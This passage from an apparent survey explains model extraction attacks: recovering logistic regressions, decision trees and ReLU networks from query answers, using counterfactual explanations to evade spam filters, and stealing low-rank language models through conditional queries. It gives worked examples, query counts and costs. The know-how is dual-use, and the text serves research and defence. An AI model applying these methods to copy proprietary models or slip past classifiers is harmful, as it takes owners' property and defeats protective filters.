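The attacker knows x and p, so each answer gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the offset). If d + 1 of these equations are linearly independent, they have exactly one solution.

Suppose the hidden weights are 1 and −2 and the offset is 0.5.

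| Input | Confidence returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | w₁ + β = 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ + β = −1.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from each of the other two gives the weights. If the attacker had queried (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the third equation would have followed from the first two, and w₂ would still be unknown. Random numerical inputs almost never cause this problem. With labels alone, the attacker would have seen only yes, yes and no, which fit infinitely many straight boundaries.

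In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues extracted binary logistic regressions this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. Google then charged at least $0.50 per thousand predictions, so at that minimum price, copying one of these models would have cost less than ten cents. The attacker can send all the inputs in one batch because none depends on an earlier answer. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used to train the model.

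Amazon's service made the attack slightly harder by converting each numerical feature into bins before applying the weights. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by changing one feature at a time until the confidence value changed. Amazon also accepted inputs with blank features and treated the blanks as zeros, so the researchers could query one feature at a time and get equations that were easy to solve. Their largest attack on Amazon took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15.

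With more than two classes, a softmax regression computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Tramèr and colleagues found its parameters by numerical optimisation. For a census model with five classes and 530 unknown parameters, their copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs after 265 queries and on 100% after 530. In principle, if the inputs have d features, d + 1 exact answers are enough to determine every probability the model will return. This is because the logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities is the difference between their scores, which is linear in the unknown parameters. The census model would therefore need 106 queries.

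Small neural networks took more queries, and the optimisation could get stuck on a copy that did not quite match. A network trained on the same census data had 2,225 unknowns. After 2,225 queries, the copy agreed with it on 98.68% of test inputs, and after five times as many, on 99.96%.

Copying a model first can also reduce the number of queries another attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues considered an attack that uses a face-recognition model's confidence values to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. Running it directly against the server takes about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for the 40 people in their example. They instead extracted the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy.

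### Finding the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree's confidence values give no such equations, because they do not vary smoothly with the input. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and confidence value, so Tramèr and colleagues used that pair to identify which leaf an input had reached.

Their example is a tree that tests an object's colour and its size, which ranges from 0 to 100. Yellow and orange objects all go to one leaf, and the tree sorts the other colours by size. Suppose the attacker starts with a red object of size 50 and changes one feature at a time.

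| Input | Answer | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 50, red | Yes, 0.91 | The starting leaf |
| 0, red | Yes, 0.74 | The tree has a cutoff between 0 and 50 |
| 100, red | No, 0.66 | It has another between 50 and 100 |
| 50, blue | Yes, 0.83 | Blue leads to a different leaf |
| 50, green | No, 0.95 | So does green |
| 50, yellow | Yes, 0.88 | So does yellow |
| 50, orange | Yes, 0.88 | Orange leads to the same leaf as yellow |

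Binary search then finds the cutoffs at 40 and 60, so the starting leaf holds red objects with sizes between those values. The attacker repeats the procedure from each new leaf until no unexplored leaves remain. With labels alone, the model would have labeled red objects of sizes 0 and 50 "yes", and this search would have missed the cutoff at 40.

The attack can also miss a cutoff when two leaves return the same label and confidence value. The 219 leaves of BigML's spam tree returned only 78 distinct answers, which is why the copy described earlier matched only 87.20% of test emails.

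Incomplete inputs largely solve this problem. If a feature is blank, BigML's tree stops at the first test that needs it and returns the answer stored there. The attacker first leaves every feature blank, which returns the answer at the root, and then fills in one feature at a time. Only the feature the root tests can change the answer. Once the attacker knows the root's test, the same method works on the level below.

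With incomplete inputs, the copy agreed with the spam tree on 99.70% of test emails, and the attack took 21,808 queries instead of 42,324. For a tree trained on tax data, whose 318 leaves all gave distinct answers, the attack produced a perfect copy with or without incomplete inputs, but using them reduced the queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

### The same models with labels only

Tramèr and colleagues also tested attacks on servers that withhold confidence values. They ran Lowd and Meek's line search on the binary models and tried three ways of training a copy on labelled queries. The simplest uses random inputs, and another uses line searches to find inputs near the model's boundary. In the third, adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a copy on random inputs, then repeatedly queries new inputs near the copy's own boundary, where its predictions are least certain, and retrains it.

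| Model | With confidence values | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Binary logistic regression | 41 queries, no errors found | About 2,050 for Lowd and Meek's search; 827 for over 99% agreement with adaptive retraining |
| Softmax regression | 260 queries, no errors found | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural networks | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 queries, 99.16% agreement on test inputs |

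These are averages over several data sets. The query budgets were multiples of the number of unknown parameters, so the figure of 2,050 means that 50 labels per parameter were enough. One confidence value per parameter gave the same result. For neural networks, five queries per parameter with confidence values gave a better copy than 100 per parameter with labels.

Adaptive retraining beat Lowd and Meek's search when the attacker had few queries, but the search was better once the attacker had enough queries to run a line search for every feature. Retraining also worked when the server converted categories into yes/no features itself, which prevents the attacker from running line searches on those features. For neural networks, choosing inputs near the boundary worked only slightly better than choosing them at random.

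Lowd and Meek's search cannot copy a model with several classes, even if all its boundaries are flat. It computes a feature's weight from how far the feature must move before the label changes, which assumes that every change of label happens at the same boundary. Suppose a model outputs whichever of three classes scores highest, where A scores 0, B scores x₁ + x₂ − 4 and C scores 3x₂ − 1.5. Starting from (3, 0), which is in class A, the attacker reaches the boundary with B by raising x₁ by 1. Raising x₂ by 1 would also reach that boundary, since B's score weights the two features equally. But the label changes to C when x₂ is only 0.5, so the attacker would wrongly conclude that x₂ has twice the weight of x₁. Raising x₂ further doesn't help, because C's score stays above B's.

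Chandrasekaran and colleagues later improved on the 2016 figures for labels. Using only labels, their modified version of adaptive retraining improved on the original's results by a factor of 5 to 224 for kernel support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries. Their attack on decision trees also used only labels and was about as efficient as earlier attacks that relied on leaf identifiers.

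However, better algorithms cannot close the whole gap. A logistic regression with 40 features has 41 unknowns, and the earlier counting argument for halfspaces implies that finding the direction of that 41-number vector to within 0.0001 takes at least about 490 labels. Each label carries one bit, while each of Amazon's confidence values had 16 significant digits, which can carry about 53 bits.

### How much rounding protects

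An owner who needs to report confidence can round it. In the example with weights of 1 and −2, rounding the answers to two decimal places gives 0.62, 0.82 and 0.18, from which the attacker calculates weights of 1.03 and −2.01 and an offset of 0.49. The copy is slightly wrong, but three labels would have revealed much less. Rounding hides more when the model is very confident. Any score of 8 or more gives a probability of at least 0.9997, which rounds to 1.00. The attacker therefore learns more from inputs near the boundary.

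Tramèr and colleagues tested their attack on softmax regressions whose output probabilities were rounded. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still far outperformed adaptive retraining with labels alone.

Rounding protected some decision trees better, because it makes more leaves return the same answer. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on all but two of the classification trees, and those two became harder to copy only at two places. Rounding confidence values did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

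### When the answer is an evasion

Some services also explain their decisions. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that gets a different label, under some measure of distance. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that the same application with $3,000 more income would have succeeded.

A counterfactual can give a spammer the lowest-cost unflagged email. If the attacker submits the ideal input, the classifier flags it, and the service measures distance by the attacker's cost function, the counterfactual is an instance of minimal adversarial cost. A single query then solves the problem that Lowd and Meek's attacker needs many labels to solve. If the returned input lies exactly on the boundary, the attacker may have to move it slightly. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada describe the search for a counterfactual as formally equivalent to the search for an adversarial example in *Counterfactual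 Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*.

Counterfactuals therefore make evasion easy in the cases that are hardest with labels alone. One counterfactual is enough when the flagged set is convex and distance is measured in a straight line, whereas an attacker who sees only labels may need exponentially many queries. One is also enough in the earlier example with only two unflagged inputs.

The service and the attacker may measure distance differently. Suppose the service uses straight-line distance and the attacker adds up the sizes of the changes to each feature. With d numerical features, the counterfactual's distance by the attacker's measure is at most √d times the minimum, or ten times for 100 features. The counterfactual is less useful if the service treats words as interchangeable but the spammer needs some of them.

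The server also takes over the attacker's work of finding an evasion, which can require considerable computation. For the earlier filter that flags forbidden pairs of words, explaining why an email containing all the words was flagged requires the server to find the fewest words to remove so that no forbidden pair remains. This is the minimum vertex cover problem. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that the difficulty varies greatly with the type of model and explanation and is unknown in many cases. Many services use faster methods that return a nearby input with a different label, but not necessarily the nearest one.

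### From one counterfactual to a linear model

A counterfactual also helps with extraction, because it reveals the labels of many inputs at once. If the nearest input with a different label is 3 units away, every input less than 3 units away has the same label as the query.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many counterfactuals are enough to recover a linear model's boundary. The number depends on how the service measures distance.

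Under straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough to locate a flat boundary. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction from the query to the counterfactual gives the relative weights, and the counterfactual is a point on the boundary. For the earlier model, with weights 1 and −2 and offset 0.5, a query at (0, 0) returns (−0.1, 0.2). The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to −2 and the boundary passes through (−0.1, 0.2), so its equation is x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 = 0. One label then shows which side is positive. The attacker can now predict every label but not the confidence values, which also depend on the scale of the weights.

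Under a linear cost that counts changes to every feature equally, the nearest input usually differs only in the feature with the largest weight. A query at (0, 0) now returns (0, 0.25). This shows that x₂ has at least as much weight as x₁, but doesn't reveal the ratio of the two weights. Any other boundary through (0, 0.25) that meets this condition would produce the same answer.

The attacker can find the boundary by collecting d independent points on it. A second query at (1, 0) returns (1, 0.75), and the line through the two points is the boundary. A query at (0, 1) would have been useless, because it also returns (0, 0.25). Otto and colleagues avoid such repeats by using the first query to find the direction in which the counterfactuals move. They then choose d starting points that are certain to yield independent boundary points. This takes d + 1 counterfactuals, unless the first query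 lies on the boundary.

Under the linear cost, one counterfactual therefore gives the attacker a lowest-cost evasion, while extracting the boundary can take up to d + 1 counterfactuals. Under straight-line distance, one counterfactual gives both the evasion and the boundary.

Otto and colleagues also considered robust counterfactuals, which a service might offer because an ordinary counterfactual stops working after the slightest change. A robust counterfactual is the nearest input that keeps its different label under any change up to a fixed size. If the attacker knows that size, one robust counterfactual and one label are enough under straight-line distance, and d + 1 of each are enough under the linear cost. Robust counterfactuals offer little protection because they at most double the number of queries.

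Some explanations report the gradient, which is how quickly the confidence value p changes as each feature changes. A gradient reveals as much as a counterfactual under straight-line distance. For logistic regression, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the weight vector, which at (0, 0) in the example is (0.235, −0.470). If the service also returns p, the attacker can divide the gradient by p(1 − p) to get the exact weights, and then calculate the offset.

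| Content of each answer | Queries to find the boundary of a linear model with 40 features |
|---|---|
| Label | At least about 490, for an error of 0.0001 |
| Confidence value | 41 |
| Counterfactual under the linear cost | At most 41 |
| Counterfactual under straight-line distance | 1, plus 1 label to identify the sides |
| Gradient and confidence value | 1 |

Researchers commonly call all these attacks "black-box" because the attacker never sees the model's parameters. *SoK* argues that the term hides large differences in what the attacker receives. The paper cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which a copy made from ten gradients was as accurate as one trained on 1,000 labels.

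The results for counterfactuals assume that the service always returns the exact nearest input and that every feature can take any value. Otto and colleagues do not cover approximate counterfactuals, yes/no features, or features that cannot change, so their numbers do not apply directly to a filter that records which words are present.

### Rebuilding a tree from counterfactuals

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed that counterfactuals can also reveal a decision tree exactly. In its setting, the attacker submits an input and a box-shaped region. The server returns the input's label and the nearest input in the region with a different label, or reports that there isn't one. The attack has three steps.

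1. Query the centre of the region, starting with the whole input space.
2. If the server returns a counterfactual, cut the region in two at the value of the feature that changed, and repeat the attack on each part. (If several features changed, cut along each of them.)
3. If there is no counterfactual, give the whole region the label of its centre.

Suppose two features range from 0 to 1, and a tree flags inputs where x₁ is above 0.7 and x₂ is above 0.4.

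| Region | Centre | Counterfactual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (0.5, 0.5), unflagged | (0.7, 0.5) | Cut at x₁ = 0.7 |
| x₁ up to 0.7 | (0.35, 0.5), unflagged | None | All unflagged |
| x₁ above 0.7 | (0.85, 0.5), flagged | (0.85, 0.4) | Cut at x₂ = 0.4 |
| x₁ above 0.7, x₂ above 0.4 | (0.85, 0.7), flagged | None | All flagged |
| x₁ above 0.7, x₂ up to 0.4 | (0.85, 0.2), unflagged | None | All unflagged |

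With five queries, the attacker can build a functionally equivalent copy and prove that it is equivalent. An attacker who sees only labels cannot prove this, because there could always be a small box with a different label between the inputs already tried.

The worst case is a tree that divides the space into a grid. If there are m features and the tree has s_i different cutoffs on feature i, the cutoffs divide the space into at most B = (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) boxes. The attack needs at most 2B − 1 queries, one for each final box and one for each cut.

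Khouna and colleagues compare this with an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to prove that it is correct. This approach, called competitive analysis, separates the cost of searching from the cost of checking the result. If the tree has n cutoffs in total, the ratio between the two attackers' queries is at most

(2B − 1) / (n + 1).

With two features and ten cutoffs on each, B is 121 and the attack needs at most 241 queries, about 11 times as many as the informed attacker in the worst case. If the 20 cutoffs are instead spread evenly over ten features, B is 59,049 and the ratio rises to over 5,600. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack can achieve a better worst-case ratio if it only cuts regions in two and treats the parts separately. An attack that combines information from different regions might do better.

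The trees in Khouna and colleagues' experiments were much easier to copy than the worst case. The counterfactual attack usually took orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 path-finding attack, but the gap was smaller for large trees trained on the data sets with the most features. The attack also worked on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected in 2016 that these combinations would resist extraction, but had not tested them. Khouna and colleagues copied forests of 100 trees, with an average of 6,855 nodes, using about 130 queries per forest. The data had only five features, three of them yes/no, and many of the trees repeated one another's cutoffs, so a much smaller tree could represent the whole forest.

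Exact counterfactuals help an attack only if it uses their exactness. Khouna and colleagues also tested two older attacks that train a copy on queries and counterfactuals as if they were ordinary labelled examples. These attacks usually produced better copies from approximate counterfactuals than from exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied and did not all lie next to the boundary.

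## Neural networks and language models as the hidden concept

Linear models and decision trees are simple enough that an attacker can often recover them exactly. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues trained copies of neural networks on the server's answers, but got only close approximations. Researchers have since found ways to calculate a network's weights directly from its outputs. Each method relies on assumptions about the network's depth and weights and about what the answers contain. Later work has removed some of these assumptions, usually one at a time.

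### Networks of threshold units

In the networks Baum studied in 1991, each hidden unit is a halfspace that outputs 1 for inputs on one side of a hyperplane and 0 for inputs on the other. The output unit applies the same kind of rule to the hidden units' outputs. The network's label can change only where some hidden unit switches, so each piece of the decision boundary lies on one hidden unit's hyperplane. A learner with membership queries can find a point on such a hyperplane by binary search between a positive and a negative example, then find the hyperplane's orientation with more searches nearby.

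Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, report that Baum proved the method works for up to four units and gave preliminary evidence that it could handle 200. They also cite Blum and Rivest's 1993 result that, for learners who cannot choose their inputs, deciding whether any network of three threshold units fits a given set of labelled inputs is NP-complete.

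### How a change of slope reveals a hidden unit

Most later work concerns rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus an offset. A unit is active when z is positive. As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, active units output z and inactive units output zero, so the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where a unit switches.

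Take a network with one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 1.5 · max(0, 2x − 4) + 1.

The attacker queries 0, 1, 3 and 4 and receives 1, 1, 4 and 7. The slope is 0 between the first two inputs, 1.5 on average between the middle two, and 3 between the last two. The network has only one hidden unit, so its slope changes only once, and the change must lie between 1 and 3. The line on the left, y = 1, meets the line on the right, y = 3x − 5, at x = 2, where the unit switches. The attacker can now write the copy 3 · max(0, x − 2) + 1, which is functionally equivalent to the original although its weights are different.

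The flat stretch on the left shows that the unit is inactive there. In a larger network, other units add their own slopes, so often neither side is flat. The bend then does not show which side is active, because 3 · max(0, x − 2) and 3 · max(0, 2 − x) bend by the same amount at the same point and differ only by the straight line 3x − 6. Cryptographers call the weights without their overall sign the unit's signature, and they recover the sign separately.

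When the network has several inputs, the attacker can compare how sharply the output bends in different directions. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), and the attacker has found that the unit switches at (1, 1), where the output is 0. For each direction, the attacker adds the outputs one step forward and one step back from (1, 1), then subtracts twice the output at (1, 1).

| Step | Output after a step forward | Output after a step back | Size of the bend |
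|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in x₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 in x₂ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 in both | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The first two rows show that the weight of x₁ is twice that of x₂ in magnitude. If the weights had the same sign, the third bend would be 0.9, the sum of the other two. It is 0.3, so the signs are opposite and the weights are proportional to either (2, −1) or (−2, 1). Units that do not switch nearby contribute only a straight line, which cancels out.

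The server's answers must have many digits because, in a large network, the attacker's steps have to be short enough to avoid the points where other units switch. If the server here rounded its outputs to three decimal places and the attacker took steps of 0.0001, the first two bends would come out as 0.001 and 0, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that x₂ has no weight.

### Guarantees for one and two hidden layers

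Jagielski and colleagues developed the first practical attack that uses only inputs and outputs to recover a functionally equivalent copy of a network with one hidden layer. Earlier methods needed gradients from the server or measurements of the hardware's power consumption. The new attack still needed outputs in double precision, about 16 significant digits.

Two later papers proved that polynomial time and polynomially many queries are enough, again with numerical outputs. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) is about networks with one hidden layer. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2023) is about networks with two hidden layers, because its title counts the output layer as the third.

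| Result | Hidden layers | Condition on the network | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Klivans and Meka | 1 | None on the arrangement of the weights | Low average squared error on Gaussian inputs |
| Daniely and Granot | 1 | General position | Exact |
| Daniely and Granot | 2 | General position, and typically fewer units in the first layer than inputs or second-layer units | Exact |

General position rules out coincidences among the weights, such as two units that turn on at the same surface and cancel each other out. Before Daniely and Granot, exact guarantees for one hidden layer required the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more units than inputs. Chen, Klivans and Meka had already dropped that condition, but their method produces an approximate copy, with error measured on Gaussian inputs.

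Approximation makes the problem easier because a network can hide a feature in a very small region. For example, three ReLUs can produce a spike:

max(0, z + δ) − 2 · max(0, z) + max(0, z − δ).

This is zero except for a spike where z is within δ of zero. An attacker who samples too coarsely can miss the spike, but leaving it out of the copy barely changes the average error.

### Networks that no attacker can extract efficiently

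A two-layer network can be much harder to copy exactly. It can have one spike for each of k features and a final unit that outputs zero unless all k spikes are present. If each feature has p possible values, the output is zero on all but about one in p^k inputs. Jagielski and colleagues use such networks, with 3k hidden units, to prove that functionally equivalent extraction can take on the order of p^k queries, even when the server returns raw numerical outputs. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so a network with only 24 hidden units can require about 1.8 × 10^19 queries. As with the hidden 20-bit string, an approximate copy is easy to make, because a model that always outputs zero is right on almost every input.

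Approximate copies can also be hard to compute. Angluin and Kharitonov's cryptographic result covers constant-depth threshold circuits, which ReLU networks can simulate. If z is an integer, max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z) is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, which is what a threshold unit outputs. A fixed-depth ReLU network can therefore compute a decryption function on bit strings.

However, someone attacking a ReLU network can also query fractional inputs, which might expose the weights. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) constructs networks for which these inputs do not help. It shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can use queries to learn every ReLU network of a certain fixed depth, even if it only has to approximate the network on Gaussian inputs.

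Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof by Das and colleagues that applies to random networks rather than specially constructed ones. It shows that statistical query learners, which use only noisy averages over the data, need a number of samples exponential in the depth to copy deep random networks with high fidelity. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a copy, is largely a statistical query method. The proof does not apply to attacks that locate individual changes of slope, because they are not statistical query methods.

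### Recovering a deep network layer by layer

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the slope method to any number of hidden layers. They treated extraction as cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, because a network and a block cipher both alternate secret linear steps with known nonlinear ones. Their attack assumes a fully connected ReLU network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It also assumes that the server returns high-precision outputs for any numerical input and that the attacker knows how many layers there are and how many units each has.

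*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for recovering a network layer by layer. The attacker collects points where the slope of the network's output changes and solves a system of equations at each one for a candidate weight vector. Points caused by the same unit in the current layer yield matching vectors, while points caused by deeper units usually do not. The attacker keeps the largest groups of matching vectors, one for each unit, and works out their signs. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs for any input and recover the second layer the same way.

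The 2020 attack found signatures in polynomial time but had to search for the signs more or less exhaustively, which takes exponential time. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method for finding the signs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) then demonstrated the complete attack on trained deep networks. None of these attacks is guaranteed to work on every network, since that would contradict the hardness results above. They rely on trained networks not having the carefully hidden behaviour used in those results.

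### When the network returns only labels

Several researchers who extracted networks from numerical outputs regarded returning only labels as a defence. In the one-input example, suppose the server reports only whether the output exceeds 3.25. The label changes at x = 2.75 but not at x = 2, where the hidden unit switches. In this case the attacker doesn't need to find the unit, because a cutoff at 2.75 reproduces every label.

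With more inputs, the hidden units affect the shape of the boundary. Suppose a network labels (x₁, x₂) positive when x₂ exceeds max(0, 2x₁ − 4). Its boundary runs along x₂ = 0 until x₁ reaches 2, then rises with a slope of 2. The bend at (2, 0) is a point where the hidden unit switches, and an attacker can find it by tracing the boundary with binary searches. With three inputs, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. Two different creases caused by the same first-layer unit determine the plane on which that unit switches. For a deeper unit, this surface is flat only in the space of the preceding layer's outputs, so the attacker has to recover the earlier layers first.

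*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gave the first label-only attack of this kind. The attack used polynomially many queries but exponential time, and the largest networks it was applied to had four hidden units. Carlini and colleagues then gave methods that, by their account, find both signatures and signs with polynomially many queries and in polynomial time. They reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a network with 832 hidden units that classified small photographs.

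That demonstration used information that a real attacker would not have. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the sign step computed the boundary's directions from the known weights and read the units' states from inside the network. Carlini and colleagues also left out the time needed to determine which bends belong to the same unit, a step they expected to take weeks.

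In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated that, with 100,000 bends, this grouping would take about 826,000 hours (94 years) for the first layer of the same architecture. Their faster method recovered that layer's signatures in 6.4 hours, although they too used the network's internals to find the bends.

### Whether the cost is really polynomial

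The 2024 analysis assumes that the attacker can find bends caused by every unit with polynomially many queries. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenged this assumption. The attacker usually starts the search for bends from random inputs, and will rarely find those of a unit that is active on almost all of these inputs. If such a unit is inactive on one input in a billion, only about one random pair in 500 million has one input on each side of its switching surface.

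Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers and 256 units per hidden layer to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then measured how often each unit was active on Gaussian inputs. Among the units in each layer that switched least between active and inactive, the chance of switching fell exponentially with depth. In a search that explored a million bends, the number of bends found for each unit was roughly proportional to its chance of switching.

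An attacker can miss a unit that is never active without harm, because it always outputs zero. But a unit that is always active passes a weighted sum to the next layer, so missing even one introduces errors into the weights recovered afterwards. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their attack could fail in some situations but considered these unlikely in normally trained networks.

The measurements show that waiting for random inputs to switch every unit can take exponentially many queries, but they do not prove that every label-only attack needs that many. Ito and colleagues proposed one that avoids the wait. An always-active unit affects where the units in the next layer switch, so the attacker can infer its effect from the bends those units produce. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the always-active unit stays active. Whether a polynomial number of queries is enough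 therefore depends partly on how closely the copy must match the original. It may be enough for a copy that agrees on all but extremely rare inputs, even when it is not enough for one that agrees on every input.

By 2026, researchers had run several tests of label-only attacks without looking inside the network:

| Work | Network | Recovered from labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Later version of Carlini and colleagues' paper | 3 hidden layers of 32 units, artificial weights | The whole network |
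| Chen and colleagues | 4 hidden layers of 64 units, trained on digits | Signatures of two layers and of 26 units in the third |
| Ito and colleagues | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 units, trained on digits or clothing | All units except those that were never or almost never active |

Ito and colleagues point out that the artificial network was unusually easy to attack. Its hidden-layer weight vectors were at right angles to one another, and its designers had adjusted the offsets so that each unit was active about half the time.

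Their own attack on trained networks finds the signs without any extra queries. When a unit becomes active, it adds a multiple of its weights to the direction the boundary faces, so on average that direction lines up more strongly with the unit's weights, or with their negative, on the active side of a bend. Comparing the two sides of 50 bends per unit gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 units in a larger test network, although that test started from accurate signatures.

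The complete attack took about 5.3 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At $0.0001 per prediction, as in earlier examples, these queries would cost about $530,000 and $10.6 million, for networks with only about 14,000 parameters. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 Gaussian inputs, which are random noise rather than pictures of digits or clothing. Ito and colleagues found no always-active units in these networks, so the test does not show how well the complete attack handles such units.

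Other researchers still describe label-only extraction as polynomial. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) do so in the title of *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, and Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) do so in a paper on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image.

### Extracting the architecture as well

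Nearly all of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and units. Daniely and Granot's algorithm already avoided this assumption for networks with a single hidden layer, because it discovers the units as it runs. For deeper networks with raw numerical outputs, Shen and colleagues find a layer's width by testing guesses. If the layer has three units and the attacker assumes five, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in two zeros, because two of the assumed units do not exist. The attacker therefore starts by guessing one unit and raises the guess until a zero appears. A separate test identifies the last hidden layer, so the attacker knows when to stop.

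Shen and colleagues demonstrated complete attacks on deep fully connected networks. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did the same for convolutional networks. A convolutional unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most of the entries in its recovered weight vector are zero. The positions of the nonzero entries show the size of the patch and how far it moves from one unit to the next. The method works with either numerical outputs or labels, because attacks using either one produce the same vectors.

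The networks were small. Those in the main tests had two convolutional layers with patches of 5 by 5 pixels, followed by one or two fully connected layers. A purpose-built network with three convolutional layers had the most varied settings, and it reached 89.3% accuracy on handwritten digits. In one test with numerical outputs, finding the architecture took about 15% of the attack's 1.5 million queries, and the attacker would have needed those queries anyway to recover the weights.

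As with the extract-and-test strategy, the attacker still has to know that the network belongs to one of these families.

### Language models and conditional queries

A language model defines a probability distribution over strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the hidden concept is a distribution rather than a function that labels inputs yes or no. In a conditional query, the learner chooses a prefix and receives information about what comes next, such as a randomly sampled next token or the probabilities of all possible next tokens. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024), the learner receives a sampled continuation up to the end of the string. A learner who gets one sampled token at a time can build such a continuation by adding each token to the prefix and querying again.

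There are far too many prefixes to query them all, so the learner needs some relation between them. For each prefix length, the distribution can be written as a table with a column for every prefix of that length and a row for every continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that prefix. The distribution has rank S if, in every such table, S columns are enough to express all the others as weighted sums.

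For example, suppose a model picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. There are 1,048,576 prefixes of 20 tosses, but each affects the predictions only by changing how likely it is that the model picked each coin. Every column is therefore a mixture of two columns, one for each coin, and the rank is 2. After two tosses, the predictions for heads-tails are halfway between those for heads-heads and tails-tails. A learner who knows the predictions for heads-heads and tails-tails can calculate the rest.

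In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random and determines the probabilities of the tokens. Any such model with S states has rank at most S. Liu and Moitra proved that a learner can copy every distribution of rank S. The number of conditional queries and the running time are polynomial in S, the number of possible tokens, the length of the strings and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy is within η of the original in total variation distance, so the probabilities they assign to any set of strings differ by at most η. Liu and Moitra's result removed a condition that an earlier algorithm by Kakade and colleagues required, called high fidelity (unrelated to the fidelity of a copy).

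Queries matter here because some hidden Markov models are believed to be infeasible to learn from random samples alone. The problem also generalises that of learning finite automata, which Angluin's L* algorithm solves by grouping prefixes that behave identically under every continuation. With low rank, a prefix may instead behave like a weighted sum of other prefixes.

The main difficulty is that small errors can grow. The copy generates text by updating a list of S weights after each token, and if every update doubled the error, 20 tokens would multiply it by about a million. Liu and Moitra choose the reference prefixes so that no weight has to be large. After each update, they also replace the result with the closest valid distribution, which keeps the errors from compounding.

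Like PAC error, total variation distance gives little weight to rare cases. A copy with η = 0.01 can be completely wrong about what follows prefixes that together account for less than 1% of the model's text. An unusual prompt written to make the model misbehave could easily be one of these prefixes.

### From low-rank probabilities to low-rank logits

Hidden Markov models are too simple to produce much meaningful language. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a similar but more realistic structure in a wide range of modern language models. They replaced the probabilities in the table with logits, the scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities, and found that a low-rank table approximates the result. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated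 or nonsensical prompts.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for copying models whose logit tables have approximately low rank. The learner submits a prefix and receives the logits of every possible next token. The algorithm builds a copy from a set of reference prefixes and a set of test continuations, then compares the copy with the model on newly sampled text. If they disagree, it adds to the test set the continuation that exposed the error and starts again.

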